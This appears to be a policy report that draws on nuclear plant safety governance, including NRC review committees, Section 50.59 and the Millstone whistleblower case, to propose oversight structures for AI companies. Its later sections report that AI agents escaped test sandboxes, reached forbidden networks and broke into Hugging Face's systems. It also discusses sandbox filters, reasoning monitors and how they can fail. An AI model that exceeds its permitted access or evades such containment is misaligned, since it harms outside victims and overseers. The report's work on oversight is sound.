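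| Frequency | Meets at least monthly | Meets at least every six months | Works daily, reports at least monthly |
| Advises | The plant's general manager | The chief nuclear officer | A senior technical executive outside power production |

The plant committee reviews the most material. Under CENG's rules, this includes every proposed test or modification that affects nuclear safety, and every request to change the licence before it goes to the NRC. The committee also investigates breaches of the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the licence. Its members know the plant well, but they advise the person who appointed them, and that person wants the reactor running. If they disagree with the general manager, the manager's decision stands, but the committee must notify the site vice president and the chair of the off-site board in writing within 24 hours.

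Licences from the 1980s typically listed what a plant had to send its off-site board: tests that might need NRC approval, proposed licence changes, violations, serious equipment problems, signs of an unexpected design flaw, and the plant committee's minutes. The minutes are particularly useful because they show which proposals the plant committee approved without much discussion. The reviewers at CENG had to cover twelve fields between them, from metallurgy to emergency planning. The off-site board's chair could bring in consultants, but the rules reserved no seats for outsiders. Utilities often recruit retired executives and engineers from other companies anyway, since a board of people who had spent their careers at the company would share most of its habits.

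The off-site board's independence is limited because the chief nuclear officer, whose reactors it reviews, appoints its chair and receives its advice. The board can therefore criticize one plant more easily than the whole nuclear division. At Constellation, direct contact between the company's directors and its review boards reduces this problem.

Quality assurance staff at CENG worked from a schedule that required them to audit every safety-related function within two years, and nobody could audit an area they helped to run. If an auditor and a department disagreed, the dispute went up through site and fleet managers to the chief nuclear officer and finally the chief executive. An outside organisation evaluated the auditors every two years.

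Work plans at CENG also marked hold points, steps that a crew could not pass without the inspectors' consent. The more senior review groups had no such power. An inspector could stop a crew from closing up a pipe, whereas the off-site board could only advise against running the reactor. AI companies could adopt hold points quite easily. For example, they could require someone from another department to confirm that the agreed safeguards are switched on before anyone connects a test environment to an outside network.

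### What the engineering group added

The engineering group's main advantage was that it had more time than the plant committee, whose members have other jobs, or the off-site board, whose members may visit twice a year. Under the NRC's criteria, the group's engineers studied the plant's operating record and experience elsewhere for possible improvements, and checked that colleagues were doing maintenance and operations correctly. The NRC expected them to have only an engineering degree and two to four years of experience, including one or two in nuclear work.

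The engineers worked at the plant but reported to an executive elsewhere, who could not be in the management chain for power production. This let them see the work every day without depending on the people who managed it. They had no power to stop that work. Under the 1982 draft licence text for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)*, the group makes detailed recommendations to a manager and, according to a footnote, is not responsible for signing off work. This limit makes some sense, because an engineer who must approve every repair soon has colleagues waiting and less time to ask why the same part keeps breaking.

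The NRC later relaxed its control over these groups. In 1993 its staff reviewed the administrative rules in the standard text for licences and found grounds for keeping about half. The NRC's *Content of Standard Technical Specifications, Section 5.0, Administrative Controls* (1993) proposed deleting the section on reviews and audits. That section had already let a company use a permanent unit, a committee or individual reviewers, as long as nobody reviewed their own work.

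Two years later the agency told existing licensees that they could move their rules on the engineering group, reviews and audits out of the licence and into the company's quality assurance plan. The reasons given in NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995) were mostly practical. Companies had been applying for licence amendments when they reorganised departments, which wasted their time and the agency's. A company still needed NRC approval to reduce a commitment in its plan, although the staff were already reconsidering how large a reduction should require it. In *Oyster Creek Technical Specification Change Request No. 336* (2007), AmerGen asked the NRC to delete the review and audit requirements from two licences, including the one for the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island.

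The rule on off-site boards was moved rather than abolished, and the boards remain normal at American plants. The engineering group fared worse. It gets one sentence in CENG's plan, which applies only to reactors whose safety reports still contain the commitment to have one. An AI company's review group has even less protection, because it exists only in company policy and no regulator has to approve a cut. The board could partly make up for this by requiring its safety committee's consent before anyone reduces the group's staff or narrows its remit.

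### Which changes need the regulator's permission

Running a reactor would be impractical if every new valve needed federal approval, so Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a licensee make a change on its own if the change stays close enough to what the NRC has already reviewed. The licensee compares the change with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, possible accidents, and the calculations showing that the safety equipment would cope with them. The licensee writes this report and must keep it up to date.

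The plant's engineers go through the rule roughly in this order:

1. They check whether a more specific regulation covers the change. If one does, they follow that instead.
2. They decide whether the proposal falls under the rule at all. A change does if it affects what equipment is designed to do, how people operate or control it, or an analysis showing that it will work. A test does if it contradicts the safety report or goes beyond the design basis, the set of accidents and conditions that the licensee must show the reactor can withstand.
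3. They check whether the proposal conflicts with the technical specifications. If it does, the company needs a licence amendment.
4. They answer eight questions about added risk. One "yes" means that the company must obtain an amendment before going ahead.
5. If every answer is "no", they record their reasons and proceed. The company sends the NRC a short summary of all such changes at least every two years.

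Four of the questions concern whether a risk would rise by more than a "minimal" amount. Under the older test, a company needed approval for any change involving an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). On a strict reading, even a trivial increase in risk could raise such a question. The revised rule allows small increases, and industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 defines "minimal" fairly concretely. For instance, a change may increase the calculated radiation dose from an accident by up to a tenth of the gap between the existing calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

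The company judges its own proposal, and the NRC may not hear of it for two years. The written evaluation still provides some check, because it must be available to inspectors, who can compare it with the safety report. But that comparison is useless if the report no longer describes the plant, as happened at Millstone.

### An AI test under the same rule

Suppose an AI company has so far tested its unreleased models in a sandbox, a group of computers with no connection to the outside world. A research team wants to give a new model internet access for a week to see how well it handles long research tasks. A filter will limit the websites the model can reach. A monitor, a second AI system that reads the model's actions, will end the run if it detects an attempted break-in. The company has no regulator to ask, so it has agreed to refer any "yes" answer to its board's safety committee.

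| Question under section 50.59, in plain words | Answer for the internet test |
|---|---|
| 1. Would an accident in the safety report become more than minimally more frequent? | **No baseline.** A break-in looks more likely, but nobody has approved an estimate of how likely it was before |
| 2. Would important safety equipment become more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | **No baseline.** The company can measure how often the monitor misses staged attacks, but has no approved rate for comparison |
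| 3. Would an accident in the report do more than minimally more harm? | **Probably yes.** Outsiders could now suffer, though the company has no agreed measure of harm |
| 4. Would a malfunction of important safety equipment do more than minimally more harm? | **Yes.** An attack that the monitor missed used to stay in the sandbox |
| 5. Could a different type of accident happen? | **Yes,** if the company's list of accidents covers only isolated tests |
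| 6. Could important safety equipment malfunction with a different result? | **Yes.** The filter could let the model reach a forbidden site through a permitted one |
| 7. Would the plan exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | **Yes, by analogy.** The sandbox is the barrier, and its limit was no outside traffic |
| 8. Would engineers depart from the method of analysis behind the safety report? | **Unanswerable.** The company has no approved method to depart from |

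The research team would have to take this test to the committee. It can work that out from a description of the old sandbox and a list of the accidents the company has considered, without knowing how likely the model is to hack anyone. A competent team could write a first version of both in a few weeks, and the company could start using the questions about new accidents, new malfunctions and altered barriers straight away.

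The questions about frequency don't work for an AI company because they depend on an earlier estimate that someone other than the research team has accepted. The question about methods works even less well. At a reactor, it prevents a company from switching to a more favorable calculation when the approved one gives an unwelcome result. An AI company can change how it measures hacking ability from one model to the next, and may have good scientific reasons to, but no outside body has approved either method.

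These gaps do little damage here because connecting a sealed sandbox to the internet is such an obvious change. They would matter much more if the committee approved the test and, six months later, the team wanted to repeat it with a more capable model. The filter, the monitor and the list of websites would be the same, so the team could truthfully report that it had altered no barrier. The decision would then depend almost entirely on whether the better model was more than minimally more likely to break into something, which the company can't answer. Many changes at an AI company are like this. Until it has an accepted safety analysis, the company should answer "yes" to that question for any substantial gain in capability, even though this would send its committee a lot of paperwork.

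### OpenAI's advisers and the dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a plant review committee is its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI created the group in the first version of its Preparedness Framework to bring together expertise from across the company and help its leaders and directors prepare for new risks. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, was to send the group regular reports.

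Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of company leaders who recommend what safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

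This is a sensible procedure, but the group has the same weakness as the plant committee, because its members advise the people who run the company they work for. The chair's short term may add to the problem. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the publication Obsolete that the group's leadership rotates in one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). The chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. A chair who expects to take another job in the company next year has some reason not to make enemies there. CENG's 24-hour rule would suit OpenAI well. The board committee's chair would get written notice the next day whenever leadership rejected the group's advice.

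The engineering team that supplies the group with evidence has been less stable. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to build threat models, run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job was in the Safety Systems organisation and offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of Safety Systems, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), citing Wired, reported that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. The merger was the second time in under two years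 that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, so the disagreement is largely about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

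Constantin objected in the original article that no single team had the whole picture any more. OpenAI's reply partly answers this objection, since Jain presumably sees the whole picture. The reporting line is harder to defend. If the July arrangement was still in place in August, the people assessing catastrophic risk reported to Jain, who reported to an executive also responsible for research. The NRC's criteria for the engineering group prohibited this kind of reporting line.

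OpenAI could fairly argue that safety researchers do better work when they sit close to the models, because they learn about new capabilities earlier and can change how a model is trained instead of objecting afterwards. Plant engineers also improve safety from inside the operating organisation. The nuclear model only requires that some reviewers sit elsewhere in the company. OpenAI could leave most of its safety researchers under Glaese and create a small separate group to check their conclusions.

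### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic gives much of this responsibility to one executive, the responsible scaling officer, whose post set the company apart in the SaferAI comparison. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough for training or deployment to continue. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, handles reports of violations, and informs the board of serious breaches.

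The officer has more authority than the nuclear engineering group ever had, and staff know whose decision it is. But when Anthropic published that version of the policy, it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan probably understood the models as well as anyone, which is an advantage, but he also helped lead the research whose safety he had to judge. An off-site board would complement such an officer well, because its members could question a decision without having a stake in the research behind it.

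### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argues for a more conventional remedy, a permanent team in each company that evaluates whether its risk management works. Most large listed companies already have internal auditors. Unlike other checkers, they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

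Schuett places them in a common scheme called the Three Lines Model. The people who make and sell a product manage its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance help and challenge them. Internal auditors then assess how well both groups are doing their work. The Safety Advisory Group and the Preparedness staff belong among the specialists, so even an excellent Preparedness team would not do the auditors' job.

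According to Schuett, auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. The studies support the proposal only modestly, because fraud is a familiar problem with known warning signs, and companies that hire good auditors may be better run anyway.

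Schuett acknowledges three limits. Audits add friction because they take up staff time that could be spent fixing the model. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for example by influencing their careers or what they get to see. The benefits also depend on whether the individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. This last limit seems the most serious for AI. The skills needed to check a fire door are widely available, but a person who can spot a badly designed test of hacking ability could probably earn more by building models.

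*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a partial way round the shortage by separating what an auditor might examine. Auditing a model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and the findings go out of date quickly. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls, activity logs and the security of the model's weights, relies more on ordinary IT and security skills. Auditing governance takes even less specialist knowledge, since an auditor doesn't need to understand neural networks to check whether the right person approved a release or whether anyone overrode a safeguard beforehand.

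A new audit team should therefore probably begin with systems and governance, and hire specialists for the models as it grows. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an employee runs the audit function and brings in outside experts. The company can then limit outsiders' access to sensitive material while letting permanent staff see more. Audits also need to be much more frequent than at a nuclear plant. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about one major model release every 110 days, which is six or seven releases in a two-year audit cycle. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, with rapid reviews when something changes.

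The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, gives companies another reason to act. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their management of systemic risks is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the checking. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks went beyond particular technical claims to how companies govern themselves.

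Internal audit would not replace an engineering group. Schuett's auditors would judge whether risk management is adequate and whether people follow it, but they work from an audit plan and examine processes more often than they look for unknown faults. In the internet test, an auditor might confirm that the right people had approved the filter, while an engineer with no other duties might spend the afternoon trying to get around it.

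### Reporting lines that would protect the reviewers

At a utility, an executive outside power production is reasonably independent of the plant. An AI company has to keep more of its executives from controlling the review. Research heads want to finish a model and product heads want to sell it, so neither should choose the reviewers, set their pay or edit their reports. The chief executive has much the same interests. CENG could let disputes end with its chief executive because NRC inspectors were also watching the plant. An AI company should let the reviewers take an unresolved dispute past the chief executive to the board's safety committee.

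The simplest arrangement would be for the head of the review group to report to that committee on all technical findings. The committee would approve the head's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal. An executive outside research and product could handle routine administration, but might not be much help with technical questions, because most of an AI company's senior technical people work in research. A company that wanted the NRC's combination of technical knowledge and distance from production might have to create a chief risk officer post, which would take a while to fill.

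Reviewers in a separate building with a separate computer system will hear about experiments late, and researchers may come to see them as a nuisance to avoid. The best available solution is the engineering group's design, which puts reviewers next to the work but has them report elsewhere. At an AI company, reviewers would sit among the research teams and have direct access to test logs, so they wouldn't have to wait for a summary. Researchers on loan could add expertise, provided that they did not review their own projects and that a permanent core of reviewers remained after they left.

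A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford the salaries of five reviewers, which would total $2.75 million a year at the base salary OpenAI offered its head of preparedness. Equity is a bigger problem, because reviewers who hold a lot of company stock lose money when their objections delay a profitable model. The board could pay reviewers mostly in cash, but it would have to pay enough to compete with research jobs that come with shares.

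## How warnings reach the board

A reviewer or a director can act on a safety problem only after somebody reports it. At a nuclear plant, the first person to notice a problem is often a mechanic or an operator, several levels below anyone who attends a board meeting. Every manager in between can delay the news or make it sound less serious. Utilities therefore have a routine reporting system and a separate office for workers who don't trust it. Workers can also go straight to the NRC.

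### Condition reports

A worker who finds a leaking valve, an out-of-date drawing or a skipped step in a procedure writes a condition report, a short record of what is wrong. Anyone with "an equipment, procedure or process problem or concern" can write one, according to Stoddard of Dominion, Millstone's current owner, in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). A large plant produces thousands a year, most about small problems. Managers encourage reports of small problems because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

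The shift crew quickly checks each new report to see whether the fault has disabled safety equipment and started a repair deadline in the licence. A group of managers from several departments then ranks the fault by severity. Companies name the ranks differently, but a minor fault typically needs only a repair and a log entry, while a moderate one needs an engineer to find the likely cause.

The most serious faults get a root-cause analysis. A small team spends several weeks reconstructing the event, interviewing the people involved and asking why each safeguard failed, until it reaches a cause that managers can remove. If a pump broke down because a mechanic fitted the wrong seal, the root cause might be that the storeroom kept two different seals under one part number. The team then has to check where else in the plant the same mix-up could have happened.

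Federal quality assurance rules require a nuclear licensee to promptly find and correct conditions that reduce quality. If a condition is significant, the licensee must also determine its cause, prevent a repeat, and report the matter to "appropriate levels of management". The rules let the company decide whether those levels include the board.

Staff also sort the reports by equipment, department and cause, and count them every few months. Ten mislabelled switches may each deserve the lowest rank, but together they suggest that one department has stopped checking its work. Directors usually see these trends and the few most serious events. This is sensible, since no director could read thousands of reports, but it makes directors depend on the managers who rank the events. An event that managers rank too low reaches the board only as part of a total, if at all.

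The totals can mislead too. If reports at a plant fall by a third, the plant may have fewer faults, or its workers may have decided that reporting them is pointless or risky. A director could ask what share of reports were anonymous, since a rise would suggest that people are afraid to sign their names.

### Concerns programs and the ban on retaliation

A worker who expects a manager to bury a report can take it to the plant's employee concerns program. Stoddard said that every nuclear plant has one, outside the normal chain of management. Program staff typically interview the worker, investigate, and report back, keeping the worker's name confidential as far as they can. The staff are still company employees, so a worker who distrusts the whole company may prefer to call the NRC.

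Section 50.7 of the federal nuclear regulations protects employees who report a suspected violation to their company or the NRC, refuse to do something unlawful, or testify. A licensee or contractor may not dismiss them, cut their pay or worsen their working conditions for doing so, and it may not use a contract to stop staff from going to the NRC. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule or take action against its licence. To get back a job or lost pay, an employee has to complain to the Department of Labor.

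The rule doesn't protect whistleblowers from dismissal for other, legitimate reasons, so disputes usually depend on the employer's motive, which is hard to prove. The NRC had doubts about the system, and in July 1993 it set up a team to reassess how it protected people who made allegations. The team sought comments from licensees and former whistleblowers, among others.

### What went wrong at Millstone

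According to the NRC, workers at Millstone's three reactors had made a large number of complaints since the late 1980s about safety and the harassment of staff. The agency's inspectors confirmed many of the complaints and cited the owner, Northeast Utilities (NU), for violations. NU still failed to handle the concerns well or to fix many of the problems.

An NRC case file shows how this worked for one employee, whose name the agency removed. He wrote to a manager named DeBarba that he was dissatisfied with NU's answers to his concerns, which included the handling of spent fuel, and that he might go to the NRC. According to the file, DeBarba did not respond. The employee later wrote that a task force was not addressing his concerns either, and took them to NU's concerns program and to the NRC, so he had used every channel a nuclear worker is supposed to use, in roughly the right order.

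The investigations mostly blamed management. NRC (1996) named the work environment and the failures of NU's managers as the primary reasons the trouble continued. In a notice on the plants, the NRC found that the top level of NU's management "did not consistently exercise effective leadership". The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, notes that NU, NRC inspectors and an independent contractor investigated separately and all found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation. A State of Connecticut advisory council put more weight on cost cutting by senior managers. These explanations are compatible, because a manager with a shrinking budget has a reason to resent an employee whose report will cost money.

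What NU's directors knew is harder to establish. They could have learned a good deal without managers' help, because the NRC had been citing the company for years. A director who asked why the same plants attracted so many complaints would have had reason to interview some of the people complaining. Leaving the matter to managers was expensive. The NRC fined NU $2.1 million, a record at the time, and the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company.

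The ban on retaliation gave the workers slow and incomplete protection. In January 1999 the NRC's chairman ordered a new review of 1996 dismissals at Millstone. The agency's inspector general had found that NRC staff first thought discrimination had probably occurred and then reversed themselves, according to NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999). NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999), the review team's report published that March, found adequate evidence that NU had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995 for raising safety concerns, but not enough evidence of discrimination in three dismissals in 1996. The NRC then cited NU for three violations, up to six years after the events.

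NRC (1997) describes the agency's plan to monitor the allegations it receives as one indicator of whether workers feel free to speak inside their company. It also describes detailed reviews of the allegations from four other plants. Allegations made to a regulator are useful to directors for the same reason, and because executives can't edit them.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble well before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report.

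| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw unexpected agent activity, including forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still did not grasp the full problem in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
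| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal software service was compromised | They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and told its developer about the flaw |
| 7 July | No new finding | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's models might be responsible | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
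| 21 July | The link was clear enough to announce | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them.

The decision of 27 June may have been understandable, though it looks bad in hindsight. The on-call staff saw odd activity in a test designed to make models hack things. Someone who hadn't heard about the events in May could easily have taken it for part of the test. At a nuclear plant, the team that noticed something in May would have written a condition report, and a responder in June could have searched for similar events. OpenAI's responders might have decided differently if they had known this was at least the second sign in a month.

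That is only a guess about their reasoning, because OpenAI has not published it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report does not describe any employee's thinking. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the decisions in May and June and the repairs of early July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own processes.

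A New York Times investigation suggests a different kind of failure. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's summary. It describes emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said no new security measures followed.

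If this is right, information got lost between teams, and executives also overruled a warning that reached them. A better incident database would help with the lost information, but it would do little when executives have read a warning and disagree with it, so directors need to hear some warnings directly.

How OpenAI learned that its models were responsible is also in dispute. OpenAI credits its own investigation of the alert on 19 July and what it learned from contacting Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on a presentation by OpenAI, reports that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that the company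 ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks and, by OpenAI's own account, became aware of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In all of these accounts, OpenAI needed information from the victim to make the connection, about a week after the break-in ended.

#### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

Most of the public information about the SSC's role covers the period after the incident. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on its tighter controls. OpenAI says the investigation and repairs went through its usual safety governance, which includes the committee. But Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain models. It is also unclear whether the committee knew on 7 July that tests were restarting, two days after staff discovered a serious compromise.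 Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish what the SSC heard, when it heard it and what it did.

Under its new plan for responding to such incidents, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The plan also includes a severity scale and clearer rules on who may stop a test and who may approve its restart.

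The monitoring behind the alerts should now be better too. The systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour did not run on the July tests, and OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the published outline of the response protocol doesn't set a severity level at which the SSC must be told of an incident. The federal rules for nuclear plants have much the same gap, but a plant's directors can also learn of incidents from NRC inspectors.

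California's complaint suggests how much a committee might miss. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these claims yet, and "losing control" may cover some trivial events. The SSC should still see any such list in full, so that it can check how staff separated the trivial events from the serious ones.

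### The dismissal of three safety employees

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

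OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking its rules, not for their views on safety. A "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, the company said in a statement that appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described publicly, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. The company also said that it encourages critical debate about safety and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. It has given no specifics. Employers often keep such details private to protect former staff, other employees or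 their own legal position.

The three gave their side on 8 October in an open letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never believed they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its rules as it went along. Korbak said separately that the company told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

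Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, the letter says, she reported it within minutes.

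They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They ask the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. The last request would take OpenAI little effort and would help even if the company is right about the dismissals, since employees can't follow a rule if they don't know what it is.

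Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and much the same is true here. The SSC is in a better position because it could ask for the investigation file and interview the three and their managers. It could then tell the remaining staff whether it was satisfied, without publishing private details. Federal investigators did something similar at Millstone and still could not settle every case, so the committee might not reach a firm answer. But a serious attempt would probably reassure employees more than another company statement.

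An earlier case raises the same problem more directly. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who wrote a memo on what he saw as OpenAI's poor security and sent it to the board after a security incident. Aschenbrenner says the company admonished him for contacting the directors and later dismissed him for leaking, though he maintains that he disclosed nothing confidential. Mowshowitz stresses that this is only one side. If the account is accurate, the rebuke is more damaging than the dismissal, because other employees would have learned from it that writing to a director could get them into trouble.

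### Whistleblower protection in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some AI workers some of the protection that nuclear workers have. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent these employees from reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

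The definition of a catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who had noticed the activity in May might have struggled to argue that it met this standard.

Reporting a breach of the act may be easier, since a large developer can face penalties for not following its published safety framework. But OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and Not For Private Gain notes that it applies largely to models used outside the company. The models in the July incident were running in internal tests. An older state law protects employees in general when they report suspected violations of the law, but much of what worries AI safety staff breaks no law.

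The nuclear rule protects a wider range of workers. Section 50.7 covers a contractor's welder as well as a safety engineer, whereas SB 53 might exclude an engineer who maintains the test servers and notices something strange in the logs. Neither law gives general protection to someone who takes company secrets to an outside research organisation. If Korbak's contacts with METR went beyond his instructions, SB 53 would probably not have protected him.

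The most useful part of SB 53 for directors is its rules on internal reports. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let covered employees report dangers anonymously and give whoever made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A board committee at OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore already ask to see every such report. The main weakness is the quarterly interval. Less than seven weeks passed between the first observation in May and the break-in, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

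### Channels a committee could demand now

A board committee could open several better channels without new laws. It should have direct access to the company's incident log, including the low-ranked entries and every decision to continue a test after an alert. Directors won't have time to read the whole log, but an independent reviewer could re-rank a random sample of incidents each month without seeing the original ranks. If the reviewer often rates them as more serious than the staff did, the committee learns that staff may be underrating incidents, which an executive summary would probably not show. A full log could help an attacker, so the company might reasonably require people to read it on its premises.

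Private interviews would show what the log leaves out. The committee should choose the names itself, include on-call staff as well as team leaders, and speak to them without their managers. It should also interview safety employees who leave. When the company wants to dismiss a safety employee, the committee's chair should get the reasons in writing before the dismissal takes effect. Executives would then have to explain the case to someone who doesn't report to them, though the company could still remove a person who had seriously broken its rules.

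Staff also need a way to reach the committee on their own initiative. A phone number and an email address are enough, as long as someone who works for the committee answers them and the company promises in writing not to punish anyone for using them. Many messages will be about pay or office quarrels, as they presumably are at nuclear plants, so the committee will need someone to sort them. The same person could receive SB 53 reports on the day they arrive, so directors don't have to wait for the quarterly summary.

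The committee should also set a deadline for managers to report to it, perhaps the 24 hours that CENG's plant committees had when a manager overruled them. The deadline should run from events that anyone can recognise, because the staff who assessed the alert on 27 June seem to have misjudged its seriousness. These events could include a model reaching a network it was supposed to stay off, a decision to continue a test after a security alert, and the discovery that a model has taken control of an internal system.

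Under that rule, the SSC would have received its first notice around 27 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and others by 28 June and 6 July. Part-time directors might well have done nothing about the first. By the third, they would have known that the same controls kept failing and had a day to ask why the tests were about to start again.

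## Outside monitors and evaluators inside the company

Condition reports, concerns programs and messages to directors all depend on employees who are willing to speak up. When the NRC stops trusting a licensee to listen to its employees or find its own mistakes, it can order the licensee to bring in an outside monitor. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices without such an order. Their daily work is fairly similar to a nuclear monitor's, since both read internal records, interview staff and write reports. But unlike a licensee under an NRC order, an AI company can dismiss its evaluators.

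### The two orders at Millstone

The NRC issued two orders in 1996, while all three Millstone reactors were shut down. The first, on 14 August, dealt with design. NU was already searching the plants for departures from their licence documents and correcting them. According to NRC (1998), the company agreed to hire independent engineers to assess the results by rechecking selected systems, which was meant to give extra assurance before any reactor restarted that NU had found and fixed its existing problems. Checking a sample kept the job manageable. If the engineers found little that NU had missed, its work on the other systems was probably sound too.

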